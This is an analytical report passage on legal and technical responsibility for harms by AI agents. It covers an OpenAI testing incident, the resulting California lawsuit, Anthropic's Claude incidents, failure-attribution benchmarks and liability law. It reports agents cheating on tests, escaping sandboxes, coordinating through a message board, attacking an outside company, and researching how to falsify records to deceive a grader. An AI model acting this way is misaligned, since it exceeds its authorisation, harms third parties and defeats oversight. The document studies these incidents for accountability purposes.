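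They disagree about how surprising the combination was. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Yet somebody at the company knew about each of these before the restart: OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, its own results showed that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, and some of its staff had known about the messages since May.

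The size of the test also made a rare event likely. If only one agent in 10,000 would ever start a message board, the chance that at least one does so in a test with 20,000 agents is about 86%. Other agents then need only find the board and join, which is much easier than inventing it. A company that runs this many agents can't treat a one-in-10,000 behaviour as a freak occurrence.

The attack was only partly foreseeable in early May. OpenAI had reason to expect that agents would cheat, because models had been cheating on tests for years, but it had much less reason to expect hundreds of them to organise an attack on another company. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and the first event of its kind is harder to foresee. An attack became more foreseeable in late May and again on 27 June, and was most foreseeable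 when OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July.

California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents would support foreseeability only to the extent that they happened before the attack and somebody knew about them at the time. Their seriousness would also matter. An agent that opened a forbidden web page would be a much weaker warning than one that used a stranger's password.

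### California's two claims

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1–100" in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. "Does 1–100" is a placeholder that lets the state add people or companies later. The state has not yet had to decide which individuals were at fault.

One claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. In California, this means something that harms or obstructs a whole community, or a considerable number of people, at the same time, such as factory smoke drifting over a town. Courts consider whether the harm is substantial and whether it outweighs the usefulness of the activity, and they can order the defendant to end the nuisance. Bonta argues that anyone with a computer connected to the internet is at risk. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's announcement of the suit,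 objects to the public bearing the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

OpenAI can answer that tests like ExploitGym are useful because they show which safeguards a model needs. It can also argue that the danger has already ended, since it stopped using the research model, tightened its sandboxes and now requires reasoning monitors on tests of its most capable models. The state replies that the danger continues, alleging that OpenAI's agents have also attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information.

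The other claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. In part, the state alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight when it didn't. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, only that its statements were likely to. This part of the case could therefore succeed even if the attack surprised everyone at the company.

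*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order against unfair practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but the sum could be enormous if it counted each person who received a misleading assurance.

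OpenAI told CNBC that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It complained that the lawsuit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Bonta's office disputes how open the company has been, alleging that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

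The point about other labs is relevant to fairness, because a regulator should have a reason for singling out one company, but it is a weak defence to the claims themselves. If every major lab knew that models misbehave in tests, then OpenAI knew it too, which makes the attack more foreseeable. Arguing that no human directed the attack would also help OpenAI little in court, because a California statute, AB 316, bars a defence based on an AI system's autonomy.

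By late November, no court had ruled on either claim. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that, in a 22 November newsletter, Bonta again accused OpenAI of having "disregarded red flags".

### Other inquiries

Several other states are looking into the same events. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve every record of the break-in, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). On 2 November, Baker reported that Delaware's Department of Justice had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). The same department had approved OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company a year earlier. Neither the demand nor the subpoena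 is an accusation, though a demand to preserve records often comes before a lawsuit.

Two actions from June 2026 are easy to confuse with these. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that a group of 42 attorneys general began investigating OpenAI's treatment of users, children and personal data. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence. Both actions began before the break-in and concern people who used the product, whereas Hugging Face was a bystander to a test of models that weren't on sale in that form.

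Hugging Face demanded repair and information more than blame. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including the details of the attack, and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The request for details is a demand for accountability, which doesn't depend on anyone at OpenAI being at fault.

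A criminal case would be harder to bring. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins said the law on hacking by AI is unclear because the offense requires that "you knowingly hack a website". Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was going on, and foreseeing that an attack might happen is not the same as knowing that one is under way.

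### The Claude incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

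In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic nevertheless judged that the models had misbehaved by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, whereas OpenAI's agents had researched ways to falsify their records to deceive the grader.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
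| --- | --- | --- |
| Attributed to the models | Cheating, refusing to give up, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals | Discounting evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness |
| Attributed to its own set-up | Missing safeguards and monitors, weaknesses in the sandbox and poor handling of early signs | A misconfiguration that connected the tests to the internet |

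The false statement about a simulation makes the Claude models' conduct easier to understand, but it stopped being an excuse once there were signs that the systems were real. Anthropic faults the models for what they did after those signs appeared.

OpenAI's agents had less of an excuse. Their recorded reasoning includes remarks that Hugging Face was outside the task and that attacking it was arguably unauthorised. It is less clear which company's staff were more at fault. Anthropic's staff gave their models false information by mistake, through a connection that nobody had intended. OpenAI's staff deliberately connected the package service to the internet and misjudged how secure it was. Anthropic's mistake looks easier to avoid in that respect. Misconfigurations are so common that a careful company would check for an open connection before starting a hacking test, and checking takes much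 less effort than finding an unknown flaw in another company's software. But OpenAI had already received warnings from the same kind of test, which makes its position worse.

Both companies divide the causes between the model and the set-up. Engineers need that division because retraining a model and closing a network connection are different jobs, but it doesn't divide responsibility between the model and the company. OpenAI trained its models, and found that the training had rewarded the kind of cheating that later led the models to Hugging Face. Anthropic trained the Claude models that ignored the evidence. If Porter and colleagues are right that AI systems can't deserve blame, every item in the table raises a question about what people at the two companies did.

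Anthropic's disclosures could not have warned OpenAI, because the first came more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. But they make it very hard for any company now running a similar test to argue that it could not have foreseen such a break-in.

### What foreseeability can establish

The Singapore judges could ask what Boonen knew when he chose the price of 10 bitcoin, but nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. Foreseeability can still link people's decisions to the attack, because the test is whether a decision made that type of event likely enough that a careful person would have guarded against it.

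Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the break-in depends on how broadly one describes it. A fair description is that agents in this test would escape their sandbox again and interfere with systems they had no permission to use. A broader description, that an AI agent might do something harmful, was true of every test OpenAI had ever run and would make all of them negligent, while nobody could have predicted that agents would enter Hugging Face on 11 July. By 7 July, OpenAI's responders had seen agents interfere with OpenAI's systems, and another team had seen them reach the internet. Attacking an outside company was not a large step further for agents with hacking skills and an internet connection.

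A foreseeable risk isn't enough to show fault, because some risks are worth taking. Uber's managers are open to blame because they could easily have reduced their risk by watching the recordings of their drivers. OpenAI could have kept its tests and run its existing monitors on them, or waited until someone had worked out why agents kept attacking the package service. Waiting would have delayed research, but OpenAI accepted a much longer delay afterwards, when it paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold.

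Foreseeability therefore strongly supports a finding that OpenAI was careless in restarting the tests as it did, but gives much weaker support for a similar finding about the test's original design. It can't show that anyone intended the attack or knew about it, which Hutchins thinks a hacking charge would require.

It also doesn't identify a person. One team saw the messages in May, responders saw them in June, and the leaders who dealt with the July compromise apparently didn't know what they meant. A court can treat the company as having known what its employees collectively knew, which avoids a responsibility gap at the company level. Blaming an individual requires more care. If whoever approved the restart on 7 July had heard only that engineers had fixed a flaw, that person may have made a reasonable decision based on bad information. The fault would then lie with those who knew about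 the message board and told nobody, or with the managers who had never decided whom they should tell.

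## Experiments in tracing a failure to one step in a chain

METR's investigators used AI tools for much of their reading of OpenAI's transcripts and found the tools often unreliable. Since 2025, researchers have tested such tools on a narrower task called failure attribution. The tool receives the full record of a failed run and must identify which component caused the failure and at which step. The tools have improved considerably, but on long runs with real mistakes they still identify the wrong step about three-quarters of the time.

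### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems into a dataset called Who&When. In each system, several AI agents work together on questions that need web searches or files. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent responsible for each failure and its "decisive error", and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

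In a failed run, the action of agent *i* at step *t* is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one would have made the run succeed. The test keeps every earlier step the same and adjusts the later steps to follow from the correction. If several errors qualify, the earliest is treated as the decisive one. In the invoice chain, changing $7,840 to $1,840 makes the later components pay the right amount, so the misreading is decisive.

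Which step counts as the decisive error depends on what "adjust" means. If it means making every later step correct, then correcting even a harmless early slip produces a success, so the earliest slip is always the decisive error. If later steps merely respond to the correction, a run with two separate fatal mistakes has no decisive error, because correcting either one leaves the other in place. The published wording favours the first reading, but the experts had to pick out the most severe mistakes, so they presumably ignored harmless slips.

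Zhang, Yin and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4o read the logs in three ways. The table averages their results over both kinds of system they studied, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Choose the half with the mistake, then halve again | 40.5% | 13.6% |
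| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for finding the step was barely better than guessing, and reading the whole log was worse. But all three methods correctly identified which agent in one system, Magentic-One, most often made the decisive error. An engineer deciding which agent to improve can use that result, but it doesn't help residents who want to know what went wrong with a single payment.

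### What has improved since 2025

The logs were part of the difficulty. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that Who&When records each agent's output but not the instructions and messages it received. They judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from such logs.

The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs with complete inputs, outputs and system settings. An AI agent that could search the full record and was given the correct answer to the task named the right component 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the inputs and settings, its scores fell to 54% and 17%. When it had the full record and could also rerun the system to test possible causes, it found the right step 33% of the time.

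Better models account for much of the other progress. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) applied a newer model to the Who&When failures without giving it the correct answers. Their method found the right step in 54% of failures by teams that a program had assembled, and in 31% of failures by Magentic-One, which people had designed by hand. The best 2025 figures under the same conditions were 17% and 9%. But the newer model scored 50% and 24% when it read the whole log at once, so most of the gain came from the model. *AgenTracer* (2026) instead describes a small model trained specifically to trace failures. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18%.

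Tracing failures in long runs remains hard. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures with an average of 156 recorded steps, compared with 22 in Who&When. Half of the runs continued for at least 48 steps after the mistake. In one, an agent planning a trip mistook the nightly price of lodging for the total cost of two nights. A later step corrected the food and activity budget, but none of the checks caught the lodging error.

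Five older methods found the right step in 30% to 36% of the Who&When failures but only 3% to 13% of these. A new method, which compares suspicious steps with the instructions behind them, found it in 24%. It named the responsible role correctly 51% of the time, though always guessing the role most often at fault in each type of task would have scored 40%. On a sample of 200 runs, the best result with any of five models was 31.5%.

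| Benchmark | Failed runs | Mistakes | Highest step accuracy in the study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, 2025 | 184 | Real | 14% |
| Who&When, retested with BLADE | 184 | Real | 31% and 54%, by type of system |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Real | 33% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | Real | 24% |
| Who&When Pro, three systems | 1,044 | Planted | 57% to 81% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the models, the length of the runs and the definition of the decisive step all vary. Some scores may also be low because the question has no single right answer. When two of LongRCA Bench's annotators independently examined the same run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts then settled the disagreements. A court should therefore treat a finding that "the failure occurred at step 73" as an opinion, even if a person made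 it.

### Planted mistakes can give themselves away

Planting a mistake avoids the disagreement, because the researchers know where they put it. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the researchers kept only insertions that turned a success into a failure. This test gives much better evidence of a cause than an annotator's reading of a log.

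A high score on planted mistakes doesn't show that a tool can trace a failure to its source. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple word classifier that judges each step's reasoning without comparing it with any other step. It found 95% to 100% of the planted mistakes in two of the systems in Who&When Pro. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found 59% of the planted mistakes in one of those two systems.

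In that system, the recorded reasoning also stopped at the planted mistake in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in some reasoning after the mistake. Guo and colleagues removed a similar clue before their tests, because one field in the logs revealed the planted step in 636 of 811 runs.

Real mistakes can be harder to find than planted ones. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a classifier that saw only the current turn found 66% of planted mistakes but 20% of real ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of planted mistakes and 55% of real ones. An investigator choosing a tool for accidents should therefore check how it performs on real failures.

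Partial credit can also make scores misleading. The task in the Aegis benchmark is to identify every faulty agent in a conversation, with partial credit allowed. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent every time scored 49%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50%. When only the exact set counted, blaming everyone scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 21%. Thompson's objection to spreading responsibility over a whole group applies here, because a list of everyone always includes the faulty agents without identifying them.

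### Rerunning the chain

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished log can't distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside it. Suppose invoice runs with a misread contractor's name often end in a wrong payment. The misread name might cause the wrong payment, or a bad scan might cause both. To find out, an engineer could restore the chain to the moment after it read the name, correct only the name, and let the chain continue.

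The restored chain has to match the original, but a snapshot can omit part of the state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which software tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state several times and continued with a fixed set of actions, using no language model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved and restored it too, all 24 matched.

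The final grade was the same in every case, so someone who checked only the outcome would have missed the problem. If a company offers a rerun as evidence of what caused a loss, it should first show that an unchanged rerun reproduces the original. The company may not be able to reproduce the original exactly if another company hosts the language model.

### Introducing a mistake and passing it on

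In one run that Guo and colleagues describe, a program correctly reported that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent introduced the mistake by misreading the pair as Honolulu and Quincy, and later steps carried it into the final answer.

BLADE looks for that step in three stages:

1. The model estimates which earlier steps each step relied on.
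2. For each decision, it examines up to two likely sources and judges whether the decision used them faithfully, introduced a mistake, passed one on or repaired one.
3. It receives these findings with the complete log and names the decisive step, which can be one without any finding against it.

Adding the findings to information about which steps relied on which raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. In real failures, a finding against a single step is weak evidence that the step was decisive. In the planted Magentic-One failures, 60% of the decisions that BLADE marked as introducing a mistake were the decisive step, but in Who&When only 12% were.

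LongRCA Bench applies the same distinction to instructions. If an agent faithfully carries out a wrong instruction, the decisive step is the instruction. The agent that received it is responsible only if it departed from the instruction or made a mistake of its own. The German patent judges reasoned similarly when they gave no credit for contributions made on someone else's instructions.

In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component is explicitly assigned to catch a mistake, the run can still recover until that component misses it, so TraceElephant attributes the failure to that component. LongRCA Bench would attribute the failure to the step that introduced the mistake, even if a later component missed it.

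The choice of rule would matter a great deal if anyone applied it to people. In the Tempe crash, TraceElephant's rule would place the decisive error with Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, because an attentive driver could still have braked. LongRCA Bench's rule would place it at an earlier step in Uber's software. Either rule is reasonable for engineers, who may want to fix the source of mistakes or the last defence against them. But naming the safety driver as the "decisive error" sounds like a finding of fault, much as the NTSB's "probable cause" did.

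A rule that blames checkers is fair only if the checker had a real chance to notice the error. The reviewing model in the invoice chain received the same fields as the model it reviewed, but not the scan or the confidence figures, so it couldn't have caught the misreading. That information was missing because of how the consultant had set up the connection before the run began. No component removed it during the run, so a tool that has to choose a step from the log can't choose the consultant's decision.

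### A planner, an executor and a critic

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, checked every stage against an answer key instead of using unreliable tracing tools. The experiment used 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and standardised exams. A planner proposed an answer, an executor answered after seeing the proposal, and a critic reviewed or changed the result. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled these roles in eight combinations.

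In the simple version of each pipeline, one model just passed its output to the next. The version with structured hand-offs validated each output, passed it on in a consistent format, and recorded whether each stage had the right answer.

Accuracy rose in 17 of the 24 comparisons, fell slightly in five and stayed the same in two. The average gain was about 17 percentage points on programming questions, 4 on exam questions and 2 on logic. The largest gain was on programming, where a pipeline of three Claude models went from 61% to 98%. A jump that large suggests the simple pipeline often failed because of the form of the answers, not the reasoning, but Barrak doesn't separate the two causes.

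The structured pipelines were also slower than lightweight single-model runs and cost two to three times as much. The best ones beat Gemini alone by about one percentage point at most. The experiment therefore supports structuring the hand-offs in a chain, but it gives little reason to build a chain when one model can do the job.

Barrak counted a repair when a stage turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a harm when it did the reverse.

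| Model | Repairs as executor | Harms as executor | Repairs as critic | Harms as critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

Claude had by far the highest repair rate, but it also had more plans to repair. The rates appear to be shares of all answers, not of wrong ones, and Claude followed GPT-4o, the least accurate planner, in one of its three combinations as executor. Gemini never followed GPT-4o as executor. A fair comparison would give every executor the same plans.

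Barrak traces a failure to the critic if the critic changed the executor's correct answer to a wrong one. If the executor changed the planner's correct answer to a wrong one and the critic didn't fix it, the failure is traced to the executor. All other failures are traced to the planner, so the critic is never held responsible for missing the planner's mistake.

Barrak concludes that the vast majority of lasting failures start with the planner. This is partly because Barrak's rule counts every question that all three models got wrong as a planner failure. TraceElephant's rule would assign many of the same failures to the critic, if catching mistakes was explicitly the critic's job. Most failures in the same set of runs can both start with the planner and get past the critic.

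### Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

Naming a single step loses information when several things went wrong together. In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed measuring a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. A factor that isn't a cause scores 0.

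Their best-known example is an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other votes would have to change before one supporter's vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6.

Suppose the invoice chain has two checkers that can both see the scan. The reader outputs $7,840 instead of $1,840, and both checkers approve it. Their degrees depend on how the consultant connected them:

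| Connection | Invoice reader | Each checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either checker can stop the payment | k = 0, degree 1 | k = 0, degree 1 |
| Either checker's approval releases the payment | k = 0, degree 1 | k = 1, degree 1/2 |

If the payment needs approval from both checkers, an objection from either would have prevented the loss, so the loss depends on each of them. If one approval is enough, an objection from only one checker would have changed nothing, because the other had approved. In that case, the loss would depend on the first checker only if the second had objected.

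The checkers did equally poor work in both cases. If any one of ten checkers could release the payment, each would have a degree of responsibility of only 1/10 even though all ten missed the mistake, which is a numerical example of the many hands problem.

The formula also works for human decisions if the person using it includes them as factors. The $10,000 spending limit has a degree of 1, because a limit of $5,000 would have stopped the payment. The consultant's decision to let either approval release the money has a degree of 1/2, because both checkers approved, and requiring both approvals would have stopped the payment only if one of them had objected.

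These degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1, so nobody could use them to divide the $6,000 the way the Miami jury divided responsibility between McGee and Tesla. When either approval is enough, the degrees for the reader, the limit and the two checkers already add up to 3. The degrees measure causal responsibility and don't show whether anyone was careless.

Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure for blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations that a person thought possible before acting. If the consultant had thought there was a 10% chance that the connection would have a degree of 1/2, and otherwise a degree of 0, the degree of blame would be 0.05. Calculating blame therefore requires knowing what the consultant believed.

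### Measuring what a log can show

Tracing a failure to one step depends on records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of how well a log connects an action to whoever ordered it. Both use the action's responsibility chain, which runs from the component that carried out the action back to the person or system that originally requested it. An auditor follows this chain through the log until a link is missing.

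- Attribution Completeness is the number of relevant actions with a fully recovered chain, divided by the number of relevant actions.
- Attribution Chain Depth is the average length of the recovered part of the chain across all relevant actions.

Suppose the administrator starts an orchestrator, which reads invoices itself and delegates payments to a payment agent. The record of that delegation is missing from the log.

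| Action | True chain, starting from the action | True length | Recovered length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open the email | Orchestrator, administrator | 2 | 2 |
| Read the invoice | Invoice reader, orchestrator, administrator | 3 | 3 |
| Look up the contractor | Payment agent, orchestrator, administrator | 3 | 1 |
| Pay $7,840 | Payment tool, payment agent, orchestrator, administrator | 4 | 2 |

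Two of the four chains are complete, so Attribution Completeness is 2/4, or 50%. Attribution Chain Depth is (2 + 3 + 1 + 2)/4 = 2, whereas a complete log would score (2 + 3 + 3 + 4)/4 = 3. One missing record broke the other two chains. The log still has a record of the administrator starting the orchestrator, but no record connects the orchestrator to the payment.

A depth of 2 means little unless one knows the true average is 3. An auditor with only the log doesn't know the true chains, so engineers can calculate these measures reliably only in tests where they know who delegated what. The measures also weight every relevant action equally, though the residents here care much more about the payment than the opened email.

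Delegation records are the most likely to be missing. Nian and colleagues built software that intercepts each tool call before it runs, typically adding a delay of only 8.3 milliseconds. The software records the call, its result and the agent that made it, but only part of the chain of delegation behind it. For example, an interceptor placed in front of a payment tool captures the payment agent's request but not the earlier message in which the orchestrator assigned the job.

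### From a step to the person behind it

Even a perfect tracing tool would identify a software component, not a person. For the plumber's payment, it would identify the invoice reader at the first step, which might lead the residents to its developer. But the consultant discarded the reader's confidence figures, and the director let the chain pay without a second signature. A complete responsibility chain would lead to the administrator who started the system, so it too would leave out the consultant and the director.

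Getting from the step to these people requires records that connect the run to the decisions made before it:

| Record | What it would show about the payment |
| --- | --- |
| The exact input to every step | The language model received no confidence figures |
| All settings and permissions in force during the run | The limit was $10,000 and one signature was enough |
| A history of who set or changed each connection, prompt and threshold | The consultant chose which fields to pass on |
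| Defaults that nobody changed, with their source | The payment tool's developer set the limit |
| The version of every component and its disclosed error rate | What the reader's developer had told its customers |
| The launch approval and the test results attached to it | Whether the director had seen a test of the whole chain |
| Alerts, their recipients and the response | Nobody received a warning |

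The builders have to collect these records before anything goes wrong. Later analysis can't recover a field that was never recorded and left no other trace, as Nian and colleagues note. Digitally signing a log afterwards can protect it from then on, but can't prove that nobody altered it earlier. That matters when agents can edit the evidence, as OpenAI's agents did.

Investigators can sometimes recover part of a missing record. Nian and colleagues developed a way to hide statistical signals in each agent's writing, so that an auditor with the right key can later identify which agent wrote which passage. In their tests, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text correctly, but the agent-level score fell to 21% to 24% in a test that removed all identifying labels. The method has to be running when the agents write, and it identifies an agent, not the person who configured it.

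Keeping complete logs, as in the table's first row, creates a privacy risk because the company would store every contractor's name, address and bank details, perhaps for years, in case of a dispute. The company could reduce this risk by encrypting the inputs and letting an investigator open only those from the disputed run.

Logs leave out some of the information investigators need. An account name doesn't identify an unknown operator, and one company's log rarely covers what happens inside another's component. A log also has no entry for a safeguard that nobody considered, such as the balance check missing from Quoine's exchange. To find such an omission, an investigator has to compare the chain with one that a careful builder would have made.

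A log also can't show why someone made a choice. A perfect record of B2C2's software would have shown who set the fallback price, but the judges needed Maxime Boonen's testimony to decide why he chose it.

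## Laws that rule out blaming the AI's autonomy

Even with a perfect log, a court must still decide who pays, and at least one company has argued that its software was responsible for itself. California has barred that kind of defense in civil cases since 1 January 2026. The EU's revised product liability rules instead let an injured person claim compensation from a software manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. Both approaches work only if there is a person or company to sue, and researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed making the AI itself answerable when there is none.

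### California's AB 316

AB 316 added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that a plaintiff blames for a harm from asserting that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". If the residents of the apartment building sued in California, the invoice reader's developer, the consultant and the management company could not use this defense.

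The best-known attempt to blame an AI's autonomy comes from Canada. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of the bill, recounts the case and reports no example of a defendant succeeding with such a defence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) called it a "theoretical defense" that nobody seemed to have used in California. The bill's author described the law as a "simple but powerful guardrail", according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that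 will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems closer to the truth, because removing a defence with no reported successes is unlikely to change many verdicts.

### What a defendant can still argue

AB 316 expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. The table shows how this applies to the invoice reader's developer.

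| Argument | Under AB 316 | Strength in the invoice case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pipeline paid the plumber by itself | Barred | None |
| The fund would have lost the money anyway | Allowed, as causation | Weak, because a correct reading would have prevented the loss |
| Nobody could have expected the misreading | Allowed, as foreseeability | Weak, because the reader gets about 5% of invoices wrong |
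| The consultant discarded our confidence figures | Allowed, as the fault of others | Strong |

The Senate added the list of permitted defences late, in its amendments of 2 September 2025. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had warned that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence about causation, foreseeability or other parties' fault. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, the amendments addressed those concerns. The governor signed the bill on 13 October.

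The amendment matters because the Assembly's Judiciary Committee had earlier written that the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system acted unforeseeably. Under the final text, a developer can't blame the AI's autonomy but can still argue that the AI's actions were unforeseeable. The argument from unforeseeability is close to Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap, and judges will have to decide when it is only the barred defence in different words.

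A defendant's liability depends largely on how precisely they needed to foresee the harm. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst, cited by Reed and colleagues, suggests that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can explain or inspect how the system works. Blycha, Myint and colleagues reply in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that a defendant only has to foresee the kind of harm, much as the Singapore appeal judges said about trading mistakes.

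One of the cases cited is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963. Post Office workers had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that severely burned a boy. The Post Office was liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion wasn't. This reasoning is persuasive when an AI agent damages files in an unusual way, because damage to files is a known risk of letting it edit them. It is less persuasive when an agent causes a kind of harm that no similar agent has ever caused.

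Jurors may be stricter than judges. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that a jury may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate.

No court appears to have applied AB 316 by early December 2026. It could become relevant in California's suit against OpenAI.

### A fall at night

AB 316 doesn't specify which company in a chain should pay, and a plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim. EU law assigns some of this liability in advance, as the following hypothetical chain shows.

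A company in an EU country answers calls from emergency buttons that elderly people wear. It uses an AI system from an integrator, a firm that combines other companies' components into a product. The system transcribes each call, prompts a language model for a summary of at most ten words, and sets the call's priority from the summary alone. A third company trained the language model.

One night, a woman presses her button and says, "I fell by the bed. I'm all right, but I can't get up." The model summarizes this as "Caller fell by the bed. Says she is all right." The system marks the call as routine, and nobody visits her until morning. After nine hours on the floor, she has muscle and kidney damage.

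Each company had made a decision that contributed:

- The model company released its model although tests had shown that the summaries sometimes left out bad news.
- The integrator set the ten-word limit and didn't pass the transcript to the stage that sets the priority.
- The call company switched off human review of routine calls at night.

It isn't obvious which decision determined the outcome. "Caller fell and can't get up" is six words, so a better model could have stayed within the limit. A longer limit might also have preserved the missing words, and a person listening to the call would probably have sent help.

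### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The revised directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the old rules, but substantially modifying one after that date can bring it under the new rules.

EU countries had until the same date to write the directive into national law. The woman would sue under her own country's version, because a directive doesn't bind private companies directly. If her country was late, its judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could. National versions may differ, for example in the defences they allow. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but countries may, within limits, remove this defence.

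Software now expressly counts as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for the resulting defects.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer's carelessness is irrelevant. Courts also have to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to go on learning after its release, as Blycha and colleagues note. This is how the directive would treat the three companies:

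| Company | Position under the directive | Its best argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrator | Manufacturer of the whole system | The system was as safe as anyone could expect |
| Model company | Manufacturer of a component, liable if a defect in the model made the system defective | The defect came from the integrator's ten-word limit |
| Call company | Only a user, so not liable under the directive | None needed, but it may be liable for carelessness or breach of contract under national law |

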